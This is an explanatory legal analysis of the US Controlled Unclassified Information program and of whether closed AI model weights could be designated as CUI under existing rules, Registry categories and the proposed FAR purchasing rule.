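# Controlled Unclassified Information and Whether AI Model Weights Could Be Designated as Such

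## What is controlled unclassified information, and how does information become it?

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the United States government's label for information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits federal agencies to protect. Examples include tax returns in government files and pending patent applications. An executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2010 and a regulation that took effect in 2016 set common rules for marking, storing and sharing CUI. Foreign governments or criminal groups might well want to steal the weights of AI companies' models. Whether those weights could be designated as CUI depends on how the program defines the term.

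A large language model converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values called weights, or parameters, and converts the result back into text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The finished weights are saved in a file whose size is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes, both small enough to fit on a portable drive.

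A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because it contains the same numbers, which give the same results when run through the same arithmetic. The thief still needs suitable chips and software that matches the model's design, but avoids the expense of acquiring training data, computing for months and working through the researchers' failed attempts. The developer cannot switch the copy off and may not notice the theft, since the original stays where it was. This applies to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a label restricting access to them would protect little.

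### From a hundred labels to one program

Agencies have looked for ways to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information since at least the 1970s, according to *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, by the Center for Effective Government, a group that campaigned for open government. Some of the labels came from statutes, while agencies created others simply because they thought they needed them. The CUI Task Force (2009), a group of officials from twelve agencies, found more than a hundred markings in use, including "For Official Use Only", "Law Enforcement Sensitive" and "Limited Official Use". It put the number of separate labeling or handling regimes at 130 or more in the body of its report but at "over 107" in the summary.

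The labels had no fixed meaning either. Two agencies could both mark a page "For Official Use Only" but attach different rules to the label, so the recipient had to know which agency's rules applied. A local police official might receive a federal document marked "sensitive" with no indication of what the label required. The Task Force found that officials in this position often hesitated to share the document with other officers who needed it.

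This failure to share information drove the reform more than any leak did. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered a system for sharing terrorism-related information, and in December 2005 President George W. Bush told agencies to standardize their labels. On May 7, 2008, Bush (2008) adopted CUI as the replacement for "sensitive but unclassified" in *Memorandum on Designation and Sharing of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. Aftergood (2008), in *White House Issues Policy on "Controlled Unclassified Info"*, pointed out that the policy would do nothing to restore public access to records that agencies had improperly withheld.

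The 2008 framework was narrower than today's program because it governed only terrorism-related information. It was also much looser, because the head of an agency could decide that such information was CUI without any statute behind the decision, on grounds such as "mission requirements", "business prudence" or security. If that power had survived and spread to other subjects, a cabinet secretary could probably have labeled model weights in the department's files as CUI on the secretary's own judgment.

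Agencies nearly kept the power to write their own authority for protecting information. Obama asked the Task Force in May 2009 to review the framework, and eleven of its twelve agencies wanted to extend CUI to all sensitive unclassified information in the executive branch. (The State Department dissented, fearing that the label would lose its focus on terrorism.) The Task Force also proposed a simpler definition, under which a "compelling requirement" for protection could come from a statute, a regulation or "departmental or agency policy".

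Obama's Executive Order 13556 of November 4, 2010, adopted the wider scope but required controls to rest on law, regulations or *government-wide* policies, which excluded the policies of individual agencies (Federal Register, *Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2010). The order rescinded the 2008 memorandum and gave agencies 180 days to submit a catalogue of the categories they wanted to keep, with the legal basis for each. It also dropped an earlier draft's proposal for a small set of tiers that would have applied across the government. Critics quoted by the Center for Effective Government had feared that such tiers would amount to a fourth level of classification.

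The CUI Registry, a public list of categories, went up exactly a year after the order, as Price (2011) reported in *New From NARA*. The detailed rule took far longer. The government published a draft in May 2015, received 29 written responses containing 245 comments, and put the final version into effect on November 14, 2016, as Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). Harris (2011) had predicted this sort of trouble in *Square Information, Round Categorization*, a law student's note written soon after the order, and was right at least about the pace. Harris expected that agencies used to overprotecting information would keep doing so, and that the office in charge would need more staff, money and authority.

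The program remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (September 2, 2026) restated that every federal agency must have a CUI program and set out what each program must contain, including training and annual self-inspections.

### Who runs the program and who may designate

The order put the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) in charge of the CUI program, and NARA delegated the job to the director of its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO writes the program's rules, reviews each agency's CUI policy, maintains the Registry and reports to the president. Each agency's head appoints a senior official to direct the agency's program, and that official names a program manager for the daily work.

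Every CUI marking depends on two decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) decides, based on existing law, whether a type of information, such as tax returns, qualifies as CUI. When it issued the final rule, ISOO (2016) explained that this "is not an agency determination". The rule leaves the decision about whether a particular item belongs to that type, such as whether a file is a tax return, to an "authorized holder", meaning any person or organization that may designate or handle CUI under the program.

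An authorized holder can be someone outside the government, such as a contractor's employee, and that person may be the one who marks the information as CUI. But every designation has a "designating agency", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as the executive branch agency that designates the item or approves its designation. An AI company therefore cannot turn its weights into CUI just by marking them. Information that qualifies as CUI must be protected even if nobody marked it. Marking information that does not qualify can count as misuse of CUI.

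The arrangement took power away from agencies. *"Controlled Unclassified Information" Is Coming*, which the Federation of American Scientists published while the rule was still a draft, stressed that there would be no secret categories and that someone outside each agency would check its claims. The article noted that classification has no comparable outside check.

The rule directly binds only executive branch agencies. It applies to companies, universities and state governments through the contracts and other agreements under which they receive or produce CUI. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that government-wide rules to put these requirements into contracts were close to final in October 2026.

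### The tests an item must pass

Before anyone may designate an item as CUI, four things must be true of it:

1. It is unclassified.
2. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it.
3. It fits a category in the CUI Registry.
4. The government created or possesses it, or someone else created or possesses it for the government or on its behalf.

The digital form of model weights does not rule out any of these. The rule does not define "information", but its definition of "document" includes computer disks, "electronic matter" and materials used in data processing. The definition also refers to writings "over which an agency has authority", and a private company's weights would meet that condition much less easily than the one on format.

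**Unclassified.** CUI falls between classified information and information that agencies need not control. Classified information falls under the Atomic Energy Act or a separate executive order, which sets the levels of confidential, secret and top secret. The rule calls information that agencies need not control "uncontrolled unclassified information", though it still gets the ordinary computer security that federal law requires for all government data. No further category exists for material that an agency merely considers sensitive. During the rulemaking, one commenter worried that law enforcement agencies might lose the ability to restrict their own investigative files. The Information Security Oversight Office answered that if no law, regulation or government-wide policy provides for control of investigative information, the agency cannot restrict its dissemination, even if it is sensitive.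 By the same reasoning, a persuasive argument that a stolen model would do great harm may support writing an authorizing law, but does not by itself allow an agency to designate the weights as CUI.

Unlike classification, the CUI label formally has no effect on public access. An agency that receives a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) must decide it by that act's criteria, whether or not the record is marked CUI. In practice, agencies can often withhold CUI anyway, because a statute that justifies the label will usually justify withholding the record too. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a Pentagon legislative proposal that would change the formal rule by letting the defense secretary withhold information solely because it is CUI.

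The key words in the definition are "required or permitted", which § 2002.4(nn) of the rule explains. Information qualifies if a law, regulation or government-wide policy (an authorizing law, for short) either requires agencies to control it or "specifically permits" them to do so. Congress does not always write permissions in plain terms, so the rule accepts indirect ones. A provision counts if it provides that information "is exempt from" some disclosure requirement, that an agency "may" release it, or that an agency "is responsible for protecting" it.

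Under the same paragraph of the rule, an agency head's broad discretion to make decisions or assess risks cannot support a CUI designation, "regardless of the source" of that discretion. For example, if a statute lets a department withhold the safety reports that factories send it, those reports qualify because the permission applies to a describable kind of information. But a statute telling the department's head to take the steps national security demands would not qualify any information, even if the head sincerely concluded that security required restricting access to a particular file. The 2008 memorandum had allowed designations based on this kind of discretion.

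The regulation also forbids agencies to cite FOIA as an authority for CUI controls (§ 2002.44). FOIA's exemptions from disclosure, including one for trade secrets, closely resemble the indirect permissions that § 2002.4(nn) accepts. If FOIA counted, a great deal of business information in government hands would become CUI. Because it doesn't, the permission to control such information has to come from another authority.

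ISOO itself cannot fill a gap in the law, because the CUI program creates no authority to control information. By ISOO's own account, the program gathers types of information that some authority already protects and standardizes how agencies protect them.

Agencies may use only the categories that ISOO has approved and published in the CUI Registry. Each entry gives a description, the markings and citations to the authorizing laws, which let a reader check whether the law covers the information in question. The list changes as agencies identify authorities missing from it. The change log of the National Archives' *CUI Registry* shows that a category for operations security was added in April 2020, and that ISOO abolished subcategories in April 2018, although the rule still refers to them.

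The categories tend to be narrow. In 2016 ISOO gave "vendor proprietary information" as an example of information that does not qualify if the Registry does not list it. The Registry has instead listed particular kinds of business information, such as the agreements of ocean carriers and marine terminal operators, so even a very valuable company secret may not match any entry.

**A connection to the government.** Under § 2002.4(h), information that a private organization generates for its own purposes and keeps on its own systems is not CUI. For example, a patent application is not CUI while the inventor is drafting it at home, but once the inventor files it, the Patent and Trademark Office's copy is CUI, even though the text is the same. This is the hardest of the four tests to meet when an AI company trains a model with its own money on its own servers.

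Section 3(b) of the order forbids agencies to designate information as CUI if there is significant doubt about whether it should be. The wording is general, and the Center for Effective Government took it to require an assumption of openness in designating information. It could also be read as a transitional instruction, because it appears in a section on a review that agencies had to complete within 180 days of the order. The 2016 rule similarly recommends, but does not require, that an official who has significant doubt about adding an extra limit on who may receive CUI leave the limit off. An agency that wanted to stretch an old category to cover model weights would first have to overcome the order's presumption against designation.

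### CUI Basic and CUI Specified

Once information qualifies as CUI, the wording of the law that authorizes its protection determines how people must handle it. If the law requires or permits protection without specifying controls, the information is CUI Basic, and one uniform set of controls applies to all information in that category. Information is CUI Specified if the law sets out its own controls.

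Patent applications are CUI Basic. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for them cites section 122(a) of the patent statute, which requires the Patent and Trademark Office to keep applications in confidence but does not prescribe how to store or mark them. Their marking is just "CUI". The difference between Basic and Specified can be slight. ISOO treated the authorities for patent applications as Specified until September 2020, when it moved them to Basic.

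Tax returns are CUI Specified and carry the marking "CUI//SP-TAX", in which "SP" stands for Specified. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page on federal taxpayer information cites section 6103 of the tax code, which sets out who may see a return and for what purpose, and an Internal Revenue Service publication on safeguards. The page also lists the penalties, most of them from the tax code and one from the Social Security Act. The CUI program has no general penalty of its own, so the consequences of a leak vary by category.

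ISOO separated CUI Specified from CUI Basic because it could not change existing statutes. Commenters on the draft rule feared that a uniform program would weaken detailed legal protections, such as those for export-controlled information, and some wanted such information left out of CUI altogether. ISOO could not leave it out because the order covers all unclassified information that the law protects. Under CUI Specified, the requirements of each of those laws still apply within the common program.

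CUI Specified is "simply different" from CUI Basic, according to Department of Commerce (2025) staff training, which warns against treating it as a higher grade of secrecy. Its special controls may be stricter than the Basic ones, or they may only cover different aspects of handling. Where the authorizing law covers only some aspects, the Basic controls normally apply to the rest. A future statute that required agencies to protect model weights without specifying controls would therefore produce CUI Basic, with the same uniform controls as a patent application. To add controls designed to prevent the theft of a two-terabyte file, Congress or a regulator would have to write them into the authorizing law.

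## Why must the information be created or held for the government?

The CUI program governs how the executive branch handles its own information. Part 2002 of the Code of Federal Regulations cites Executive Order 13556 as its only authority. An executive order can direct how agencies treat their files, but imposing duties on private companies generally takes a statute or the company's consent. Section 2002.4(h) stays within that limit by covering only information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for it or on its behalf. This requirement excludes ordinary business information, even when it is sensitive.

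Under a separate limit in § 2002.1(f), Part 2002 binds private organizations only through agreements. Agencies that share CUI should sign such agreements "whenever feasible", so a company could receive CUI without agreeing to protect it. The National Archives' *CUI Frequently Asked Questions* tells contractors not to follow the program's requirements until a contract or agreement directs them to. An AI company's weights could therefore be CUI without the company having any duty to protect them.

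### What connects information to the government

The simplest case is information that an agency creates. If Department of Defense engineers train a model, its weights meet the requirement of a government connection from the start.

Information also meets the government-connection rule if an agency merely possesses it, regardless of who made or owns it. A filed patent application meets the rule this way, and so would a copy of a company's weights on a department's server, even if the license left all rights with the company. The copy would still need an authorizing law and a category in the CUI Registry before anyone could designate it as CUI.

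The definition also covers information that an outsider creates or possesses "for" the government, a word that § 2002.4 does not define. A company that trains a model that an agency ordered seems clearly to create the weights for the government. A company that stores an agency's model possesses the weights for that agency. The definition does not mention money, so who paid is only evidence of whom the company made the weights for. If a company spends its own money building a model to an agency's specifications, hoping for a sale, lawyers could argue either way about whether it made the model "for" the government.

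Section 2002.4(hh) defines "on behalf of". A private organization acts on behalf of an agency when it operates a computer system, or maintains or collects information, in order to process, store or transmit "Federal information", unless those activities are incidental to providing a product or service to the government. A firm hired to run a department's personnel database acts on the department's behalf, but a furniture company that keeps the department's delivery addresses so that it can ship chairs does not, because keeping the addresses is incidental to supplying the furniture.

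An AI company that sells a department access to a chatbot resembles the furniture company, at least as far as its weights are concerned. It keeps the weights on its servers so that it can provide the service, and the weights are its own information rather than the department's. (The department's questions to the chatbot are another matter, since those did come from an agency.)

The exception for incidental activities narrows only the phrase "on behalf of", while the definition of CUI covers information that someone creates or possesses "for *or* on behalf of" the government. ISOO explained "on behalf of" in the Federal Register in 2016 while deciding which security standard applies. Agencies must hold organizations that run systems on their behalf to the standards for the government's own systems. When agencies share CUI with anyone else, they must write a different standard, NIST SP 800-171,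 into the agreement. This second standard would be unnecessary if only organizations acting on an agency's behalf could hold CUI.

A company that trains a model on an agency's order therefore cannot avoid the government-connection rule by calling the training incidental to delivering a product. The narrower phrase matters more for information that builds up while a contractor does an agency's work. For example, the General Services Administration (2024) says that data contractors create while operating federal information systems on the government's behalf is CUI.

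### The exclusion for private information

The definition excludes information that a private organization "possesses and maintains in its own systems" if that information "did not come from, or was not created or possessed by or for" an agency or someone acting for one.

The exclusion in that phrase makes sense only if the information must meet both conditions, meaning that it did not come from an agency and was not created or possessed by or for one. Read literally, the first "or" means that meeting either condition is enough. Weights that a company trained under an Army contract did not come from the Army, so they would not be CUI as long as they stayed on the company's servers. That reading would cancel much of the main definition, which expressly includes information that outsiders create for the government.

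The history of the exclusion supports this reading. Commenters on the draft rule asked how far the rule reached beyond the government. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) answered that information is not CUI "by definition" if private organizations generate it themselves and do not create, collect or possess it for the federal government. ISOO joined the two conditions with "and", and said it had slightly revised the definition to clarify the point. It also said that a contract's CUI terms would not cover such information.

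Many AI companies train and run their models on computers rented from cloud providers, but this probably does not affect whether their weights are CUI. The exclusion applies only to information that a company keeps "in its own systems," and the rule does not explain whether a rented system counts. However, losing the exclusion does not by itself turn information into CUI. Weights on a rented server would still have to meet the main definition, and a private cloud provider that stores them for a private customer does not possess them for the government.

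### When an agency holds a copy of the same weights

The government-connection rule is harder to apply when a company trains a model for its own business and later gives an agency a copy of the weights. The agency's copy meets the rule because the agency possesses it, but the company still has its original file, which contains the same numbers. The exclusion covers only information that was not "possessed by" an agency. An agency now possesses this information, so the company's own file may have lost the exclusion.

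Section 2002.4 offers some support for treating a company's copy of its model weights as CUI if an agency's copy is CUI. It distinguishes information from documents, and defines a document as a thing that "constitutes or contains information", including the original and any copies. The company's file and the agency's file would then be two documents containing the same information. If CUI status belongs to the information, it should apply to the weights wherever they are stored.

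The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) made a similar argument in its 2016 explanation, writing that it would be "nonsensical" to make the government protect information while letting others leave "the same information" unprotected. In its view, information should be protected if the law required it, regardless of who held it or how much protection would cost. This argument applies unusually well to model weights. Guarding only the agency's copy achieves little, because a thief can get the same weights from the company's copy.

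In context, though, the passage is about information that the government provides to others. ISOO was replying mainly to universities and research organizations that wanted lighter security requirements for the CUI they held. It answered that the duty to protect this information does not disappear when an agency shares it. A company that gives its weights to an agency sends information in the opposite direction. The company's original was never in the government's care, so sharing a copy creates no new gap in protection.

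ISOO's statement about self-generated information applies more directly to this case. Its application depends on whether the private organization generated the information itself and whether it creates, collects or possesses that information for the government. An agency's separate copy changes neither fact, because the company still trained the model itself and still keeps the original for its own business.

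The broader reading would also produce odd results. A taxpayer's own copy of a tax return would become CUI once the Internal Revenue Service received the return, as would an inventor's draft once the Patent and Trademark Office had the application. This would not burden people without agreements, since § 2002.1(f) leaves them free of any duty. But if a defense contractor has already agreed to protect CUI, the agreement could cover its own tax returns and patent drafts just because agencies hold copies.

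The exclusion applies to a "non-executive branch entity", a term that leaves out foreign organizations under § 2002.4(gg). If a French AI company gave a US agency a copy of its weights, the exclusion would not cover the file that stays in Paris. That file could then be CUI under American rules if the agency's possession of one copy covered every copy. It is much more sensible to read "possesses" in the main definition as referring only to the copy the agency has. On that reading, an American company's original is also outside CUI, even without the exclusion.

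If the words "possessed by" an agency refer only to the company's own copy, as this narrower reading holds, they add little, because the exclusion already requires that the information "did not come from" an agency. This counts against the narrower reading, since lawyers usually prefer one that gives every word an effect. But "possessed" still has an effect in the phrase "possessed … for" an agency, which covers a company that stores an agency's files, and regulations often contain redundant words.

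ISOO's later guidance also favors the company. The National Archives answers describe CUI in a contractor's hands as information that the contractor created or collected for the government, or that the government shared with it. A company's own product fits neither description, even if an agency has a copy. According to the answers, industry may also generate CUI on the government's behalf "depending on the terms of the contract".

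The National Archives' post *Transitioning to CUI* states that all CUI in a contractor's possession is also "federal contract information", a broader class that contractors must give basic protection. This class covers nonpublic information that the government provides, or that someone generates for it, under a contract for a product or service. Weights that a company trained for its own business are not federal contract information, because the government did not provide them and the company did not generate them for the government. If the post is right, they cannot be CUI while the company holds them either. The post states that it is not formal guidance, so it shows how the program's staff understood the definition but does not settle the matter.

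Practitioners make the same distinction between the two copies. *Government Contractors Ultimate Guide to CUI*, from the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, explains that information can be CUI for an agency but not for a contractor, and gives a contractor's existing proprietary information as the main example. Mississippi State University's *What is Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)?* states that CUI does not include proprietary information that a private organization owns. That description of the regulation is too broad, because an agency's copy of privately owned information can still be CUI, as the patent application shows.

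On balance, the company's own copy remains excluded from CUI. The text alone leaves some doubt, but ISOO's stated purpose and later guidance both support treating the copies separately.

### The proposed purchasing rule

Most companies that take on CUI duties do so through government contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's main purchasing rulebook. The FAR Council, which writes it, represents the White House's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA. On June 23, 2026, the Council proposed adding CUI terms to the rulebook in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). Its follow-up notice, *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), cites the proposal as 91 FR 37550 and lists the CUI order and the 2016 rule among the measures the proposal would implement.

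The proposal would give the FAR its own definition of CUI. The definition opens with the same words as § 2002.4(h) and keeps the exclusion for information in a contractor's own system. It also adds an exclusion that Part 2002 lacks, under which information that a contractor creates or possesses would not be CUI unless a law, regulation or government-wide policy "specifically" requires *the contractor* to protect it. The Council lists this change under the heading "Contractor Proprietary Information Status as CUI" and attributes it to comments on an earlier version from January 2025.

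The proposed FAR definition differs considerably from § 2002.4(h), under which it is enough that a law requires or permits *an agency* to control the information. The patent statute, for example, imposes its duty of confidence on the Patent and Trademark Office and not on inventors, so a copy held by an inventor who is a government contractor would fall outside the FAR definition. An AI company could rely on the same exclusion unless a law specifically required it to protect its weights.

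Read literally, the new exclusion goes well beyond proprietary information. It refers to anything that a contractor "creates or possesses", which would include patent applications that the Patent and Trademark Office sent to a contractor for processing. The patent statute does not specifically bind that contractor, so the applications might stop being CUI once the contractor received them. The Council is very unlikely to have meant this, because the contract clause in the same proposal requires contractors to protect CUI that agencies give them. The heading suggests that the Council meant the contractor's own business information, and the final rule may need to make that explicit.

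The proposal treats duplicate copies in two slightly different ways. Its general definition repeats the language of Part 2002, so information loses the exclusion if an agency "possessed" it. The clause that would go into contracts omits that word. It excludes information in a contractor's own systems that did not come from an agency and was not "created by or specifically for" one. Under the clause, an agency's possession of a copy of the weights would not affect the company's original. The word "specifically" would also help a company that developed a model for the general market and then sold it to customers including the government.

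Another paragraph of the clause covers proprietary information that a contractor owns and provides to the government. The contractor must identify this information, and the government then decides whether it must be handled "by the Government as CUI". Under that wording, the agency is responsible for its own copy, and the contractor has no corresponding duty for the original. This is the clearest official support for treating the two copies separately, but it comes from the purchasing authorities, not ISOO, and the rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 23, 2026.

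Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a proposed framework in which the agency would list the CUI in each contract on a standard form. A contractor that had reason to believe other information was unmarked CUI would have to report it within 72 hours and protect it until the contracting officer decided. The January 2025 version allowed eight hours to report.

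A cautious official might overreach by listing a company's own weights on the form, but listing them would not make them CUI if they did not meet the definition. In response to this concern, ISOO said in 2016 that contractors can object through normal contracting channels. A company would probably have to use those channels or the rule's procedure for challenging designations, because under § 2002.1(h), Part 2002 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

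The FAR Council also proposes a lower tier of protection for "covered Federal information", which contractors would have to guard with basic security measures. This tier would cover only information that the government provides or that someone creates for the government, so weights that a company trained for its own business would not qualify either.

### The similar limit on classification

The classification system has a limit similar to the CUI program's. Executive Order 13526, which has governed most classification since 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. None of these is true when a company trains a model for itself and keeps the weights on its own servers, so officials could not classify those weights under the order, even if they believed the weights were as dangerous as any state secret.

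CUI could reach some copies of private weights that classification might not. Information meets CUI's government-connection rule if an agency simply possesses it, whereas classification requires government ownership, production or control. Suppose a company lends an agency its weights for two weeks, on terms that forbid further sharing and require the agency to delete the file afterward. The agency clearly possesses that copy, but whether it controls the information is open to dispute.

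Nuclear information is an exception to the limit on classification. The FAR's definition of classified information covers material that the government owns, produces or controls, but also "privately generated restricted data". The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy classify this data under its own procedures. The definition of CUI has no similar provision for privately generated information, and Congress has passed no equivalent act for model weights.

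### Weights trained privately for private customers

A company might train a model with its investors' money, keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to businesses and the public. Those weights are not CUI, however much harm their theft might cause, because the company made them for its own business and no agency has a copy.

Private funding does not guarantee that weights fall outside the rule, nor is it required. If a company used its own money to train a model specifically for an agency, the weights could still meet the rule. The proposed FAR definition would also exclude some government-funded research, namely basic and applied research at universities and laboratories under National Security Decision Directive 189, a Reagan-era policy on keeping fundamental research open. Private customers are better evidence than private funding that a company did not make the weights for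 the government.

Selling to an agency would not normally make a company's own copy of its model weights CUI. An agency that only queries the model never possesses the weights. If the agency receives a copy, that copy may become CUI, provided that an authorizing law and a Registry category cover it. The agency would then have to protect its copy, but the CUI rules would not apply to the company's servers, even though a thief could steal the same weights there. Closer dealings, such as a contract for a custom model, can lead to a different result.

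## Which existing CUI categories could model weights fit?

Most categories in the CUI Registry, such as those for visas and grand juries, have nothing to do with AI models, but a few might cover weights that meet the government-connection rule. Whether weights fit a category depends on its description and the law that authorizes it.

### How the Registry is organized

The National Archives' CUI marking list contained 126 categories as of March 2026, including two for NATO information and nine provisional categories that date from September 2018. The National Archives sorts the categories into 20 groupings by subject, including Defense, Privacy, Critical Infrastructure and Proprietary Business Information. These groupings are only for display, so a file cannot qualify as CUI just because it concerns defense or business in general.

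Under § 2002.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the Registry must also include the procedures for ending controls. A category can be both Basic and Specified if several laws authorize it and only some of them set their own handling rules. Anyone who marks a file in such a category has to work out which law covers it. This may matter little in practice because, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, the standards for Specified information are in many cases the same as those for Basic, with one or two differences.

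None of the 126 category names contains a reference to artificial intelligence or model weights, and neither does the Registry's change log. The log's last entry is from September 2022, but the log is incomplete, since one category cites a later White House memorandum (M-24-04). Weights could still fit an existing category, because categories generally describe what information is about rather than the kind of file that holds it.

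### Controlled Technical Information

Controlled Technical Information (CTI) is a defense category, and the only one discussed here that can impose duties on a company for files on its own servers. The National Archives defines it as technical information "with military or space application" that is subject to controls on its use, copying or release. The definition excludes information that is lawfully available to the public without restrictions, so it doesn't cover open-weight models.

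Closed weights easily count as technical information, which covers both technical data and computer software. Lawyers could argue about whether weights are software, because they are numbers that a program reads rather than instructions. The answer would matter little here, since the examples of technical information include data sets as well as code.

It is harder to say whether weights have a "military or space application", because the same general-purpose model can plan a supply convoy or help with algebra homework. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Clarifying Guidance for Marking and Handling Controlled Technical Information* (2021) supports a broad reading. It includes critical technologies in CTI and describes them as essential to goods or services that contribute, or could contribute, significantly to any country's military potential. The weights of a leading AI model could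 plausibly meet that description.

The other examples in the guidance are much closer to military work. They include drawings used to manufacture weapons, technical information from the department's purchasing and maintenance programs, and data that someone could use to build or operate military equipment. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, also set a narrower test in its *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2023) for a program called FIRE. When information about software reveals no vulnerability, the guide treats it as CTI only if the software is "non-commercial", which it defines as a system the government uses. By that test, a chatbot sold to the public would not be CTI merely because an army could use it, although a version built into a military system might be.

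The weights must also be subject to controls on access or release. The 2021 guidance ties this requirement to the department's distribution statements, labels that limit who may receive a technical document. CTI is information that would qualify for one of the restrictive statements, B through F, if circulated. Officials normally apply these statements to the department's own technical material and would have no reason to apply one to a model that a company trained for its own customers. Export controls might provide the necessary restriction for some models.

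Controlled Technical Information (CTI) is a CUI Specified category based on a clause in defense contracts, 48 CFR 252.204-7012. The clause covers information that the Department of Defense provides to a contractor and information "collected, developed, received, transmitted, used, or stored" by the contractor in support of the contract (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). It therefore applies to files on the contractor's own computers. A company with no defense contract or subcontract has no duties under the clause.

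Running an ordinary commercial model on an Army project does not make its weights CTI. A company that trained a model for the public and later ran it to write a report for the Army has, in a sense, "used" the weights in support of a contract. But the clause covers the weights only if they are already CTI or belong to another CUI category that requires controls.

**DARPA's treatment of trained models.** The Registry does not mention weights, but DARPA has been deciding for years when a trained model is CTI. Under DARPA's *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2017), written for a program on securing military equipment, a trained neural network was CTI if the contractor had trained it on a data set that was itself CTI. The algorithms used to train and run the network were not CTI. This makes sense because training stores some of the data's content in the weights, and someone who has the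 weights may be able to recover part of it.

DARPA's *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2026) goes further. It covers a program called DICE, which aims to get groups of AI agents to organize themselves and carry out long missions in "contested environments". DARPA treats two kinds of model as CTI in this program:

- models that someone trained or fine-tuned on data from the department
- the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

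The first kind continues the 2017 approach. If a company fine-tunes its commercial model on military data for DICE, the fine-tuned version is CTI, but the original is not CTI on this ground because it contains nothing from the department. Guarding only the fine-tuned version may achieve little, since fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly and a thief who takes the original gets most of the model's abilities.

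The second kind depends on size and secrecy, regardless of the training data. DARPA marks these weights as both CTI and Export Controlled, citing only entry 4E091 in the export control list. It does not cite the defense contract clause, which it cites for models trained on the department's data. The amount of computation used in training does not show that a model has a military application, so DARPA may have assumed that models in a military program meet that part of the CTI definition.

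It is also unclear when the second rule would apply. The guide covers only material that DICE generates, and a program about coordinating AI agents seems more likely to use a very large model than to train one. The guide is good evidence that at least one agency thinks weights can be CTI, but it does not cover models that companies train outside the program, and DARPA cannot add a category to the Registry or redefine an existing one.

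Some military-funded models fall outside CTI. The Office of the Secretary of Defense exempts fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Officials must decide that a project is fundamental before it starts, and the project cannot involve any information covered by the defense contract clause. A university that trained a model under a grant for such research could normally publish the weights. For other research the department funds, program officials decide whether the results qualify as CUI, and according to the guidance, they do not always qualify.

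### Proprietary business information

Besides its narrow categories for business information, the Registry has a general one called General Proprietary Business Information. The National Archives describes it as material relating to a company's "products, business, or activities", including trade secrets, product research and future designs. Closed weights fit this description better than any other in the Registry. They are the core of the company's product, and they are usually a trade secret because they are valuable and the company keeps them private.

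The weights must also be covered by an authorizing law, and the category has both Basic and Specified laws. For nonpublic data that a business treats as proprietary, the *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* for FIRE cites two laws. One, 29 U.S.C. 664, concerns trade secrets that workplace safety officials obtain, and would rarely apply to an AI model. The other, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), applies to the whole federal government and makes it a crime for federal officers or employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless a law authorizes the disclosure.

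The guide also mentions FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. DARPA correctly lists the exemption as a remark and not as a reason for the CUI marking, since FOIA cannot be an authority for CUI controls. An agency could mark a company's weights as CUI under the Trade Secrets Act and separately rely on Exemption 4 to withhold them if someone requested them under FOIA.

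All of this concerns the government's copy of the weights. Suppose a company lends its weights to an agency for evaluation, and the agency hires consultants to help. The agency's staff would have to protect the copy, and so would the consultants if their contract required it. The FIRE guide limits such information to federal employees and contractors, and requires DARPA's staff to coordinate any release with the owner. The company would remain free to publish or sell its weights.

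A company that gives the government its weights still has to mark or otherwise restrict them if it wants to limit their use and disclosure. The Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* sets out a notice that allows the government to use the data only for evaluation or under a financial agreement with the company. Under the same notice, the government may use or disclose information that carries no appropriate marking or other restriction. The page's examples of protected information include data that a company developed at its own expense, but this example excludes computer software. If weights are software, that example doesn't cover them, although they could still qualify under others, such as trade secrets and intellectual property.

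### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government wanted companies to report weaknesses in power grids, pipelines and other vital systems, but companies had reason to fear that competitors or people suing them would obtain the reports. In 2002 Congress created a program to protect information that companies submit voluntarily. The program's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), and the category is CUI Specified.

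The program covers nonpublic information related to the security of critical infrastructure, such as attack records, vulnerability assessments and recovery plans. A security audit of an AI company's data center could qualify if the data center were critical infrastructure. Weights fit less well because the program covers information about how well assets are protected, and weights are themselves the asset.

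The rule's term "protected system" might cover the weights of a few specialized models, but it does not cover those of a general chatbot. The term includes software and stored data that affect critical infrastructure. If a model helped to run a power grid, its weights would be part of a protected system, and information need only be "related to" that system's security to qualify. A general chatbot falls outside the term because the rule defines critical infrastructure by the damage that its "incapacity or destruction" would do. Copying a model's weights leaves the original running, and the definition does not address the danger of what a thief does with the copy.

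Even if the weights qualified, the program would protect them only if the company chose to submit them, under section 29.5(b). The company would send the file to a program office at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, or to an official the office had designated. It would have to include a statement that it expected protection and a signed certification that the information was not customarily public. CISA would treat the file as protected as soon as it arrived, while officials decided whether it qualified.

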